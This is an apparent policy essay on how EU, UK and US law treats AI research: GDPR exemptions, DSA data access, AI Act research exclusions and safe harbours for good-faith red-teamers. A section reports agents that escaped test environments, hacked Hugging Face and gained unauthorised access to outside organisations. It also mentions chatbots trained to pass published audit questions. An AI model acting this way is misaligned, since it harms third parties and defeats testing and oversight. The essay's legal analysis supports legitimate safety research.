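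The GPT-NL project keeps control of its finished model and offers it under a free licence for research and a paid one for business, with part of the revenue going to the publishers who supplied text. This arrangement works only because the project does not release the model openly. If anyone could download the weights from a public website, the project would have to rely on users' honesty to keep research and commercial use separate.

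### Functional separation and secure environments

In 2013, European data protection regulators set out the idea of functional separation, asking organisations not to use research data to support decisions about the individuals concerned. The EDPB's draft does not use the term, but it lists several measures that have the same effect, including internal barriers between research data and people's contact details, and contracts that limit what a recipient may do with the data. The S&D amendment to the Digital Omnibus would go further and separate research use from making money.

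Separating research data from other uses works well for a hospital, which can keep a study of old records away from the doctors and insurers who deal with the same patients. It works much less well for a company that trains models. The research team can lock up the posts it trains on, but if it gives the trained model to the product team, whatever the model learned from the posts goes with it. To be effective, the separation would have to cover the model too, and the product team would then get only the findings, such as which training method works best.

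A secure environment enforces the separation by technical means. In the EDPB's example, a public education agency holds coded records of pupils. Researchers with an approved plan can analyse the records remotely but cannot download them, and only aggregated figures without personal data may leave the environment. This stops a company from secretly copying the records and, unlike a licence, does not depend on users following the rules.

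It is hard to decide whether a trained model may also leave a secure environment, because a model looks like an aggregate but can reproduce parts of its training data. One of Drabczyk and Tarkowski's interviewees reported that no training method yet reliably makes models memorise less. The environment's staff could use existing tools to compare a model's output with its training data. Until such tests are reliable, it would be safer to treat the model like the data itself.

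Neither measure can be added after a dataset has been released. A secure environment does not protect records that are also on a file-sharing site, as those in MS-Celeb-1M were after Microsoft withdrew it. If the material was already public, as web pages are, a company can collect it again, and the remaining protections are opt-outs and the ordinary rules on scraping.

### Deleting models

Regulators can also require companies to delete algorithms and models developed from the data. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had already collapsed, to delete data about Facebook users that an academic had collected through a personality app, along with any algorithms derived from it. In 2021, a settlement with the same agency required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the face recognition models it had trained on users'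 pictures. In a 2024 opinion, the EDPB accepted that European regulators may order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model if less severe measures would not be enough.

Deletion is the only one of these remedies that takes away the profit, so it is the most likely to make a company ask where its data came from. It works as long as the company keeps the model on its own servers and sells access. A deletion order does not reach people who have already downloaded open weights, or the models they have built from them. When the official copies of the face datasets were removed, users mostly switched to other copies, which suggests the same would happen with open weights. Peng and colleagues think clearer withdrawals would help somewhat. Microsoft explained only that its research challenge was over, so users had no reason to think they should stop using the data.

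### What open datasets let outsiders see

LAION's researchers had a good reason to publish their dataset, because OpenAI had trained its CLIP model on 400 million image-text pairs that outsiders could not inspect. Schuhmann and colleagues argued that closed datasets like this had concentrated research in a few industrial laboratories, and that their own dataset gave the research community its first chance to audit a collection on this scale. Open Future's *LAION vs Kneschke* (2024) welcomed the first Hamburg judgment as good news for transparency in general.

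Outsiders did examine LAION's data. Willison and Baio built a search tool for its images before they built the one for Meta's clips. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected child sexual abuse images, many of which specialist organisations confirmed. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed. Outsiders could not have examined OpenAI's pairs in this way. Willison, an independent programmer, might also have struggled to get access to a secure environment that admits only qualified researchers with an approved plan.

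Transparency is a limited argument for open datasets. People can inspect an open dataset's contents, but they cannot learn from it who trained on it. Cleaning LAION-5B did not change the models that companies had already built. Studying a dataset does not require a right to sell products trained on it, so the case for transparency supports open access for inspection but not commercial use. That case is also stronger for a list of links to pictures already online than for a collection of faces.

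Openness also exposes the wrong people to lawsuits, since researchers who publish a dataset are much easier to sue than a company that never publishes its own. EVOX Productions, which photographs cars, is suing Stanford University over pictures that ended up in ImageNet. *Was ImageNet offered illegally?* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that the claim of direct infringement survived Stanford's motion to dismiss, and that arguments on whether the university can win without a trial were due to start in December 2026. Stanford relies on fair use. EVOX does not concede that building a dataset and training models on it are fair, but it told the court that its claim focuses on the offering of the pictures to the public.

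This risk already affects public projects. HPLT, an EU project, spent €6 million on cleaning web text and produced 50 terabytes in 200 languages. Its lawyers could not establish a clear right to share the result, so other teams repeat the work. Drabczyk and Tarkowski's interviewees want a right to share training data across borders, in secure hosting, for verification, peer review and bias testing. Such a right would keep most of the scientific benefit of openness. It would not help an outsider like Willison, and how well it prevented companies from using the data would depend on the security of the hosting.

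### The three projects

The company in the training project could try to avoid the compatibility test by giving its forum posts to a university. The university would clean them for a study of online language and publish them, and the company would then train its chatbot on the public dataset. Under the EDPB's draft, giving the posts to the university needs no compatibility test if the university is doing genuine research. But the company's training would need one, and the company can hardly claim to be collecting the posts for the first time when it already held them. A competitor that downloaded the dataset could make that claim more plausibly. Either way, the university would have published 10 million people's posts, some of them about illness, without a good reason for not using a secure environment.

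Functional separation suits the in-house safety study. The staff who trace the bias can study the posts in a closed environment and give the product team only their conclusions, for example that the chatbot learned a prejudice from one part of the forum. If they hand over a corrected model trained on the posts, the separation fails. The company could avoid that by having the product team correct the model without the posts, though the result would be somewhat worse.

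An outside auditor's collection of questions and harmful answers is valuable to anyone who builds chatbots, including the company under audit. If the auditor publishes it, the company can train its chatbot to pass those questions, and the next audit that uses them will miss problems it should find. A research-only licence would not prevent this. Auditors can protect the test by publishing their method and results and withholding some of the questions, but this makes the audit harder for others to check.

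## Access to data for safety research

A company that relies on a research exemption decides for itself that its work is research, and has to defend that decision only if a regulator or court questions it. A researcher outside the company can qualify for every research provision in the GDPR and still have no data to study, because an exemption relaxes the duties of people who hold data but does not require them to share it. An outsider who wants to find out how a platform recommends posts, or how often a chatbot gives its users harmful answers, therefore needs someone else to grant access.

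Research exemptions help companies that already hold a lot of data. Outside researchers can get data through access rules, but they must pass checks first. Those who obtain personal data this way also need the exemptions, because the GDPR applies to them too.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The strongest right of access in EU law is in the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The Commission's list of these very large services includes ones run by Meta, X, Google and TikTok (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Operators must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health and minors. Article 40 lets researchers obtain the operators' data to study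 those risks.

Article 40(4) gives only vetted researchers access to data that the public cannot see, such as the results of a platform's internal experiments. Article 40(12) covers publicly visible platform data, which researchers usually need in bulk. The conditions for access under the two provisions overlap.

| Condition | Non-public data, Article 40(4) | Public data, Article 40(12) |
|---|---|---|
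| Affiliation to a research organisation | Required | Not required |
| Independence from commercial interests | Required | Required |
| Disclosure of who funds the research | Required | Required |
| Ability to keep the data secure and confidential | Required | Required |
| Data necessary for the research and proportionate to it | Required | Required |
| Purpose | Research on systemic risks or on the measures against them | Research on systemic risks |
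| Free publication of the results | Required | Not required |

The European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* explains that, for the first condition, the DSA uses the 2019 copyright directive's definition of a research organisation. A recital adds that this can include civil society organisations that do scientific research in support of a public-interest mission. Because the two laws share a definition, the LAION copyright litigation could also help to decide who can get data from platforms such as TikTok. It would do so if Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what a research organisation is.

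The DSA is stricter than the copyright directive on independence. A company-funded institute can still be a research organisation under the directive. To become a vetted researcher under the DSA, someone at that institute must also show independence from commercial interests, a term the DSA does not define.

National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators approve vetted researchers. Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country, which gives a preliminary view, but the coordinator in the country where the platform is established makes the decision. That is usually Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because most of the very large services have their EU base there. According to the law firm Matheson's guide, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, the coordinator then sends the platform a reasoned request for the data, the platform can ask for changes,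 and the two sides can go to mediation. The DSA lets a platform object that it does not have the data, or that disclosure would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. The coordinator monitors researchers after granting access and can withdraw it.

Researchers who want public data normally apply to the platform itself. This lighter rule spares them the regulator's procedure, but it means the company they are studying is the first to decide whether they are independent and whether they need the data.

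### The record of vetted access

The Commission's detailed rules on vetted access, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), took effect on 29 October 2025. One team applied for TikTok's data the day before, when the application portal opened. The Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, the period the rules allow.

The team failed five of the seven tests, as its members recount in the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). The regulator found that they had not proved their status as vetted researchers, explained their independence from commercial interests in enough detail, or sufficiently shown that they could keep the data secure. These are mostly failures to provide enough evidence, which do not show that the team was ineligible. Two of its members had taken part in an earlier data access pilot, so they were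 better prepared than most applicants. But the Irish regulator published its guidance only in February 2026, long after the team had applied.

By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for social media data to study risks such as illegal content, opaque advertising and AI features. A Commission official said the next day that no researcher had yet obtained any data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In June, Matheson reported that the Irish regulator had still not ordered a platform to provide data. At least one application had been refused in the procedure's first seven months.

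Some of this delay is normal for a new procedure that involves several regulators and much confidential information. Applying should also become easier as the platforms publish catalogues of their data, because it is hard to show that a dataset is necessary without knowing whether it exists. The cost of applying may be a more lasting problem. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that researchers need data to win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the time and legal help that an application takes. Researchers are interested in access, as 116 of them answered a survey about Article 40 in 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

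### Public data and the fine on X

The rule on public data has been in use longer. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) summarises studies in which researchers reported opaque vetting, unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. Researchers who are granted access may receive less data than an ordinary user can see, because the platforms decide which formats, types of account and older posts to include. A researcher studying how a rumour spread, for example, could miss part of it without knowing.

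In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, including its failure to give researchers access to public data. X's terms of service had forbidden eligible researchers to collect public posts independently, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The other two breaches concerned X's blue check marks and its register of advertisements. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the decision and called it a secret censorship ruling, although the DSA requires the Commission to publish such decisions (Digital Watch, *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*).

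The Commission has also opened several other proceedings and accepted binding commitments from the shopping platform AliExpress. National coordinators assess individual applications for vetted access, but the Commission is responsible for enforcing platforms' compliance with it too. It had not needed to do so by mid-2026, because no coordinator was known to have ordered a platform to hand over data. The fine shows that the Commission will act on a clear refusal, but it is weaker evidence of how the Commission would handle a dispute over whether a particular dataset contains trade secrets, which is probably how an AI company would resist.

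### Access to chatbots

AI companies have recently come under Article 40. In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and Reddit as a very large platform, according to Peers. The DSA has no category for large AI services, as the researcher Katrin Weller noted in a conference talk cited in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). ChatGPT qualifies instead because it can search the web. OpenAI's duties start four months after the Commission notifies it, around the end of 2026.

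The public-data rule will be of little use for a chatbot, since people's conversations with it are private. A vetted researcher could ask for more, such as figures on how often users receive dangerous medical advice, or the results of the company's own tests. It is uncertain whether a designation as a search engine covers conversations in which ChatGPT does not search. The forum company in the three test projects is probably too small for Article 40 to apply, unless it has a very large number of readers who don't post.

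Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, run evaluations and request access to the most advanced models. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but the Act gives outside researchers no right to apply for access on their own initiative. The office's own capacity is limited. The unit that uses these powers had 36 people when it received them, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

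### The British power

UK ministers can create something similar under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which also contains the UK's loose definition of scientific research. The Act lets them make regulations that require online services to give information to independent researchers who study online safety. It leaves most of the detail, such as who may apply and who decides, to those regulations.

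Under the same statute, a company can decide for itself that its work meets the definition, but a researcher who wants a company's data has to wait for ministers to act. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, published in September 2026, Boutopoulou still described access as harder to obtain than before. She was the lead author of a report on the subject for a publicly funded taskforce. Her examples are Twitter, now X, which withdrew free access for academics in 2023, and Meta, which closed its CrowdTangle monitoring tool in 2024.

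### The AI Act's two research exclusions

The AI Act gives outside researchers no access, but it gives developers two exclusions that they can apply to themselves. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. A company building a product can use only the second exclusion, because the first depends on what the system is for.

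The Act does not define scientific research. In the legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) reads the first exclusion narrowly. Pistillo argues that the word "sole" rules out a model with several purposes, and that Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately, giving it only the exclusion for work before release. To tell scientific from product-oriented research, Pistillo draws on a similar distinction in the EU's chemicals law. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, whereas product-oriented research includes scaling up production. Pistillo derives two tests from this, the scale of the work and its purpose.

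Two of his examples of scientific research come from AI safety. One is the "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, such as a hidden objective, so that they can study the fault in isolation. The other is mechanistic interpretability, which is research into how a model computes its answers. His examples of product-oriented research are training methods that patch vulnerabilities in existing systems and ways to use computer chips more efficiently. Most people would consider patching a vulnerability safety work, so on this reading a safety purpose is not enough to make research scientific.

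Pistillo doubts both tests. He questions the test of scale because some scientific projects, such as CERN's Large Hadron Collider, are very large, and the GDPR's concept of scientific research does not depend on scale. A test of purpose alone is also unclear, because a general finding about how models learn may end up in the company's next product. He is more confident that the exclusion is narrow than about where it ends.

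The AI Act's research exclusions favour keeping a model private, although independent checking depends on publication. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish a model alongside a paper, on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, could be liable under the Act, because publishing can count as putting the model on the market. A company that privately tests an unreleased model is covered by the exclusion in Article 2(8). A separate exclusion for many free and open-source systems reduces this difference, but it has exceptions.

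### Agents that left the test environment

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 led to a dispute over the second exclusion. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office considered the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said its requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

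Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. A Commission official, speaking anonymously, disagreed, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

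Scannell has the better argument on the wording. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for first use, or for one's own use, for its intended purpose, and nobody supplies an agent that breaks out of a test. The exclusion in Article 2(8) also depends on whether the product has been released, not on whether the test was contained, so an effect on the market does not obviously end it.

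The Commission has other arguments, though, and some are stronger than the comparison with a virus:

- Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The definition of that phrase concerns planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, which fits an escape badly. It fits better if the company deliberately gave the agent access to the live internet.
- A company may already have been using the model for its own work. Pistillo argues that internal use of an AI system can count as putting it into service, in which case the exclusion had ended before the incident. He calls this an open question.
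- Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. Both companies already have models on the EU market. They could reply that a duty attached to a released model does not extend to tests of an unreleased one.

The Commission seems to be moving towards the last of these. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Neither company had publicly relied on the research exclusion in these reports, so for now the argument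 for it comes from outside lawyers.

The purpose of the exclusion also counts against a wide reading. Pistillo suggests that the law may regulate scientific research more lightly because controlled conditions limit the damage if something goes wrong. Hugging Face and the three other organisations were not taking part in a test and had no chance to protect themselves. If the exclusion still applies here, a developer can decide for itself that a test is outside the Act, and outsiders will learn only what it chooses to disclose.

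### Whether a wide concept of research helps safety researchers

Many safety researchers work in or with AI companies. One argument for defining research broadly is that a narrow definition would burden these researchers and so make AI less safe. This argument holds only if much safety research depends on companies, legal limits on research hinder it, and only a broad definition would remove those limits.

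The first premise is true, since companies have the models, the computing power and the records of what users ask. Some of the research Pistillo uses to illustrate the scientific exclusion comes from companies, including an OpenAI study that trained small, unusually simple models to make their workings easier to understand.

The second premise holds for only some legal limits. The staff who carry out the in-house safety study already have the forum posts, and research status would spare them the GDPR's compatibility test. The AI Act hardly restricts them, because most of its duties fall on the chatbot's supplier, not on the people studying it. If the staff train a small copy of the model without certain posts to see whether the bias disappears, the copy could fall under the Act's research exemption in Article 2(6), as long as nobody uses it for anything else. A corrected version that the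 company sells would be a product, so the exemption would not cover it.

An outside auditor can question a company's chatbot without any research status. She cannot learn how real users are treated, or read the company's own test results, unless the company agrees or the law forces it to, and a broader definition of research would not change that. If the company grew large enough for the European Commission to designate its chatbot under the Digital Services Act, a university group could apply for data under Article 40. A paid consultancy could not, because it is not a research organisation and works for commercial clients. Even the university group might wait so long that the company had already replaced the model.

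The third premise is the weakest. A rule can cover safety research in companies without covering the production of chatbots if it depends on what the researchers do with the data. For example, Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data would not be enough. They must delete the data afterwards. An ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so this provision would probably not cover the in-house safety study. But lawmakers could extend the same approach to such studies without deciding whether training a chatbot is science.

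Widening access rules to include company researchers would let companies learn about their competitors' products. If Article 40 did not require independence from commercial interests, OpenAI's safety staff could request Google's internal data, and Google's staff could request OpenAI's. Regulators would have trouble telling safety requests from commercially motivated ones. The independence test excludes some good researchers, but it protects both the public and the companies that have to provide data.

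### Whether it discredits the access rules

The opposing argument is that a broad concept of research lets developers claim the same status for products as for safety research, which discredits the rules that give genuine researchers access. The first claim is plausible. The company in the training project would have an obvious reason to present its final training run as an experiment, and the dispute over escaped agents shows how easily people apply a research exclusion to tests of a future product.

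The DSA takes its affiliation test for vetted researchers from copyright law, so if a court accepted almost any non-profit as a research organisation under copyright law, it would become easier to qualify as a vetted researcher. A non-profit controlled by a company could then pass the affiliation test, but it would still have to prove its independence. The GDPR's concept of scientific research, which AI companies most want to widen, plays no part in the affiliation test, so a wide reading of that concept would not make any company a vetted researcher.

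The other way is through a loss of trust, for which there is some evidence. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, told the New York Times in April 2023 that Reddit should not give its data to some of the world's largest companies for free, and the company began to charge for large-scale access. AI developers' demand for posts thus gave Reddit a reason, or at least a justification, to restrict a service that researchers also used. But those developers were collecting public data without claiming to be researchers, so the example shows that commercial collection can lead to researchers losing access, not that false claims to research status can.

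The slow start of vetted access does not support the argument that developers' claims have made regulators more suspicious of researchers. Lawmakers wrote the independence test in 2022, before most of the current disputes about AI training. The Irish regulator refused the TikTok application because the evidence was insufficient, and the research team has published nothing to suggest that the regulator suspected a commercial purpose. Supporting the argument would take a later refusal that cites developers' claims as a reason for suspicion.

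The argument is more convincing about the in-house safety study than about the access rules. If the company claims research status for both that study and the final training run, a regulator has good reason to doubt both claims, because the same company made them about the same posts. The staff cannot prevent their employer from claiming research status for the training run, however carefully they run their study.

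Under a wide research exemption, a company can decide for itself to train a chatbot on 10 million people's posts and start immediately, while an outside auditor has to prove her independence before she can see how the chatbot treats people. Stricter conditions on the company's exemption would not shorten her wait. To get access sooner, auditors would need a right of access that also covers smaller AI services, legal protection when they test a system without the company's permission, and faster decisions under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act.

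## Legal protection for good-faith researchers

An auditor without access to a company's internal data can still test its chatbot through an ordinary account. She does not need approval to start, but she may break the company's terms of service and face claims over how she tests and what she collects. The research exemptions in data protection and copyright law protect her against only some of these claims. For the rest, she depends on a good-faith safe harbour, a promise or rule that shields researchers from legal action or account bans if they test a system responsibly.

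### What an outside tester risks

| Risk | Who can act | What a research exemption does |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the terms of service | The developer | Little: EU law voids terms that stop a research organisation from mining, but the auditor may break other terms |
| Account ban | The developer | Nothing |
| Computer misuse law | Prosecutors, and in the US also the developer | Nothing |
| US ban on bypassing technical locks | Anyone the bypassing injures, and sometimes prosecutors | Only an exemption from that ban helps |
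| Data protection claims | People who appear in the answers, and regulators | Softens some duties, such as individual notice |

Developers' terms commonly forbid users to bypass safety measures or collect answers automatically. An auditor often has to do both, because a model that refuses a direct request may comply with a disguised one, and a few answers are weak evidence. The developer could sue her for breach of contract, but closing her account is simpler. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that the generator reproduced scenes from well-known films, then banned the new account he opened. A ban can also undermine a copyright defence in the EU, since the exception in Article 3 of the copyright directive requires lawful access.

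Authors Alliance, which represents academic authors, points out that the contracts US libraries sign for electronic journals and books can take away rights that researchers would otherwise have under fair use, whereas EU law protects text and data mining for research from such terms.

In the US, criminal law is less of a threat to researchers than it used to be. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access to a computer "without authorization", and prosecutors once argued that breaking a website's terms could count. In Van Buren v United States (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted the statute more narrowly. A federal appeals court then held in 2022 that scraping public web pages probably does not violate the Act, but the scraper in that case, hiQ Labs, later lost to LinkedIn on the contract claim. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for research in the public interest.

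Section 1201 of the US copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), prohibits bypassing technical locks, such as encryption, on copyrighted works. It applies even if the person's use of the work would otherwise be legal. Statutory damages can reach $2,500 for each act, so an automated test that bypasses locks many times could become very expensive.

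Data protection law affects the auditor because a chatbot's answers may contain facts about real people, and she becomes the controller of any such data she saves. Companies have also used privacy as a reason to stop research. In 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers shared the political advertisements they saw, citing its privacy obligations under a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order. An FTC official replied that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

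Companies sometimes sue researchers. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had counted hate speech on the platform, partly for scraping posts in breach of its terms. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. Disputes over testing AI models seem to lead to closed accounts more often than to lawsuits.

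### How existing texts define good faith

Computer security researchers faced most of these risks long before chatbots existed, so the available definitions of good faith come from their field. In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Its definition closely follows the one in an exemption from section 1201 that the Librarian of Congress grants for three years at a time. Companies that invite outsiders to report flaws also define good faith in their disclosure policies. Many borrow model terms from projects such as Disclose.io, whose *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools* offers a lawyer-reviewed framework.

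| | Justice Department policy | Section 1201 exemption | Typical company policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects against | Federal criminal charges for computer misuse | Liability for bypassing locks | The company's own claims |
| Subject | Security flaws | Security flaws | Whatever the company lists, usually security flaws |
| Conduct | Designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public | The same, on a lawfully acquired device or with the operator's permission | Stay within the listed systems and avoid users' data |
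| Use of findings | Mainly to make that class of systems, or its users, safer | The same, and not in a way that helps copyright infringement | Report to the company before publishing |
| Who judges | Prosecutors | Courts | Often the company |

None of these definitions requires a university post, a publication or a non-commercial motive, so they can cover the many researchers who earn their living from consultancies or from the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws. The Justice Department excludes abuse, such as looking for flaws in order to extort money from the owner. Both official definitions require that the researcher access the system "solely" to test, investigate or correct a flaw, but the information needs only to serve safety "primarily". A consultant may therefore be paid for a test, but may not also use that access for another purpose.

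All three protections leave gaps for outside auditors. The Justice Department's policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. The section 1201 exemption requires the operator's permission if the software runs on someone else's computer, as a commercial chatbot does, so it does not protect an auditor when the developer objects. A company's own policy may let the company decide whether the auditor acted in good faith. All three cover research into security flaws, and it is doubtful that a chatbot's giving worse medical advice to one group of patients counts as one.

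### The exemption that the Copyright Office refused

Researchers tried to close the last of these gaps in the US Copyright Office's 2024 review of section 1201 exemptions. The proposal began as a petition on bias in generative AI (IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023)). It grew into a proposed exemption for research on bias and other harmful behaviour, which IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) calls "trustworthiness" research.

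Supporters at the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024) included Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and lead author of the safe harbour proposal discussed below. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which lobbies for security researchers, cited the many signatories of an open letter as evidence that legal uncertainty was discouraging research. The opponents on the Copyright Office's list were an app developers' association and the bodies that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs.

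The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress followed her advice. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she accepted that the trustworthiness of AI matters but found that the harm came from "third-party control of online platforms", not section 1201. She thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, from HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for businesses, gives thin evidence as another reason. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Copyright Office must consult, supported the researchers.

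The refusal still helped researchers to some extent. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the Office clarified that common AI research techniques do not breach section 1201 on their own. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses.) On this view, disguising a request to a chatbot does not circumvent an access control, because the chatbot answers whatever it receives. The Office's interpretation does not bind a court, but a developer would find it awkward to argue the opposite.

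Perlmutter's main reason seems right. An exemption from section 1201 would not have stopped Midjourney from banning Southen, because no technical lock was involved and a company may generally choose its customers. It would have removed a smaller risk, a lawsuit against a tester who bypasses encryption or a password.

### The next review

The U.S. Copyright Office repeats the review every three years. In *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office reported that it had considered 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions and intended to recommend all but one, on the repair of medical devices. The security research exemption should therefore continue from October 2027 to October 2030. There were four petitions to renew it, according to Disclose.io's security policy newsletter, *Policy Pulse* (2026). One was from the computer scientists Blaze and Bellovin, *Petition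 to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026).

The Office sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. First comments are due on 7 December 2026, opposition comments on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), from an investment newsletter, mentions six of the classes, on subjects such as captioning, video games, smart televisions and repair. None of the six concerns AI testing. Who decides may also change. Techdirt reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in June 2026 that would move several powers over copyright from the Library of Congress to the Register, whom the president would appoint.

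One of the renewed exemptions lets university researchers bypass locks on e-books and films for text and data mining, provided that they obtained the copies lawfully and keep them secure, according to Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). When the Association of American Publishers raised the use of the exemption for AI, the Office replied, according to Gayed, that compiling training datasets for AI models "is permitted by the exemption". The exemption covers only researchers at non-profit institutions of higher education, and people working under their direction, for scholarly research and teaching, so it would not cover a company that did the same.

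### The safe harbour proposals

Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* while the Copyright Office was still considering the exemption. They examined the policies of leading AI developers and found that the terms meant to deter malicious users also deterred researchers. Several developers protected people who looked for ordinary security flaws, but seldom those who tested models for harmful answers. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

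"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI developers make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for the same work. Account bans matter at least as much as lawsuits in practice, and the technical promise is the more original part of the proposal.

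A promise not to suspend researchers' accounts is also harder to keep, because a researcher who tests whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison sends the same messages as a poisoner, and software that blocks poisoners will block the researcher too. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers either let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, approve researchers in advance, or offer a transparent appeal with independent review after a suspension. Advance approval protects the study from interruption but favours people with institutions behind them. An artist like Southen would probably have to rely on the appeal, which would restore his account only after his project had been damaged.

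The follow-up paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025), deals with what happens after a researcher finds something. Computer security has an established routine in which the finder reports a flaw privately, the company repairs it, and the finder then publishes. AI has no equivalent for problems such as bias or dangerous advice, and a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. The paper recommends three measures:

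- a standard report form, together with rules of engagement that researchers follow while testing
- disclosure programmes at AI companies that cover all kinds of flaw and include a safe harbour
- a coordination centre that passes each report to every company the flaw affects

The rules of engagement are the most useful part for defining good faith, because a company or court can check whether a researcher avoided real users' data and reported a dangerous flaw before publishing it, but can only guess at her motives.

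### Who has adopted such terms

Developers' firmest commitment to protect researchers is probably in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act. The code is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree to give independent outside evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing and publishing. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten others. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

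OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and Meta refused. The code comes close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, because it covers safety as well as security and addresses account bans as well as lawsuits. But each company publishes its own criteria for choosing evaluators, so an auditor the company has not accepted gets no protection. The code also gives researchers no obvious way to enforce the promise themselves.

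On 20 January 2026, HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a template that any company can adopt (SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026)). A company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorised, promises not to sue and waives terms of service that would restrict the research. This covers only the company's own systems. If a researcher tests a shop's chatbot that runs on another firm's model, the shop's promise does not bind the model's developer.

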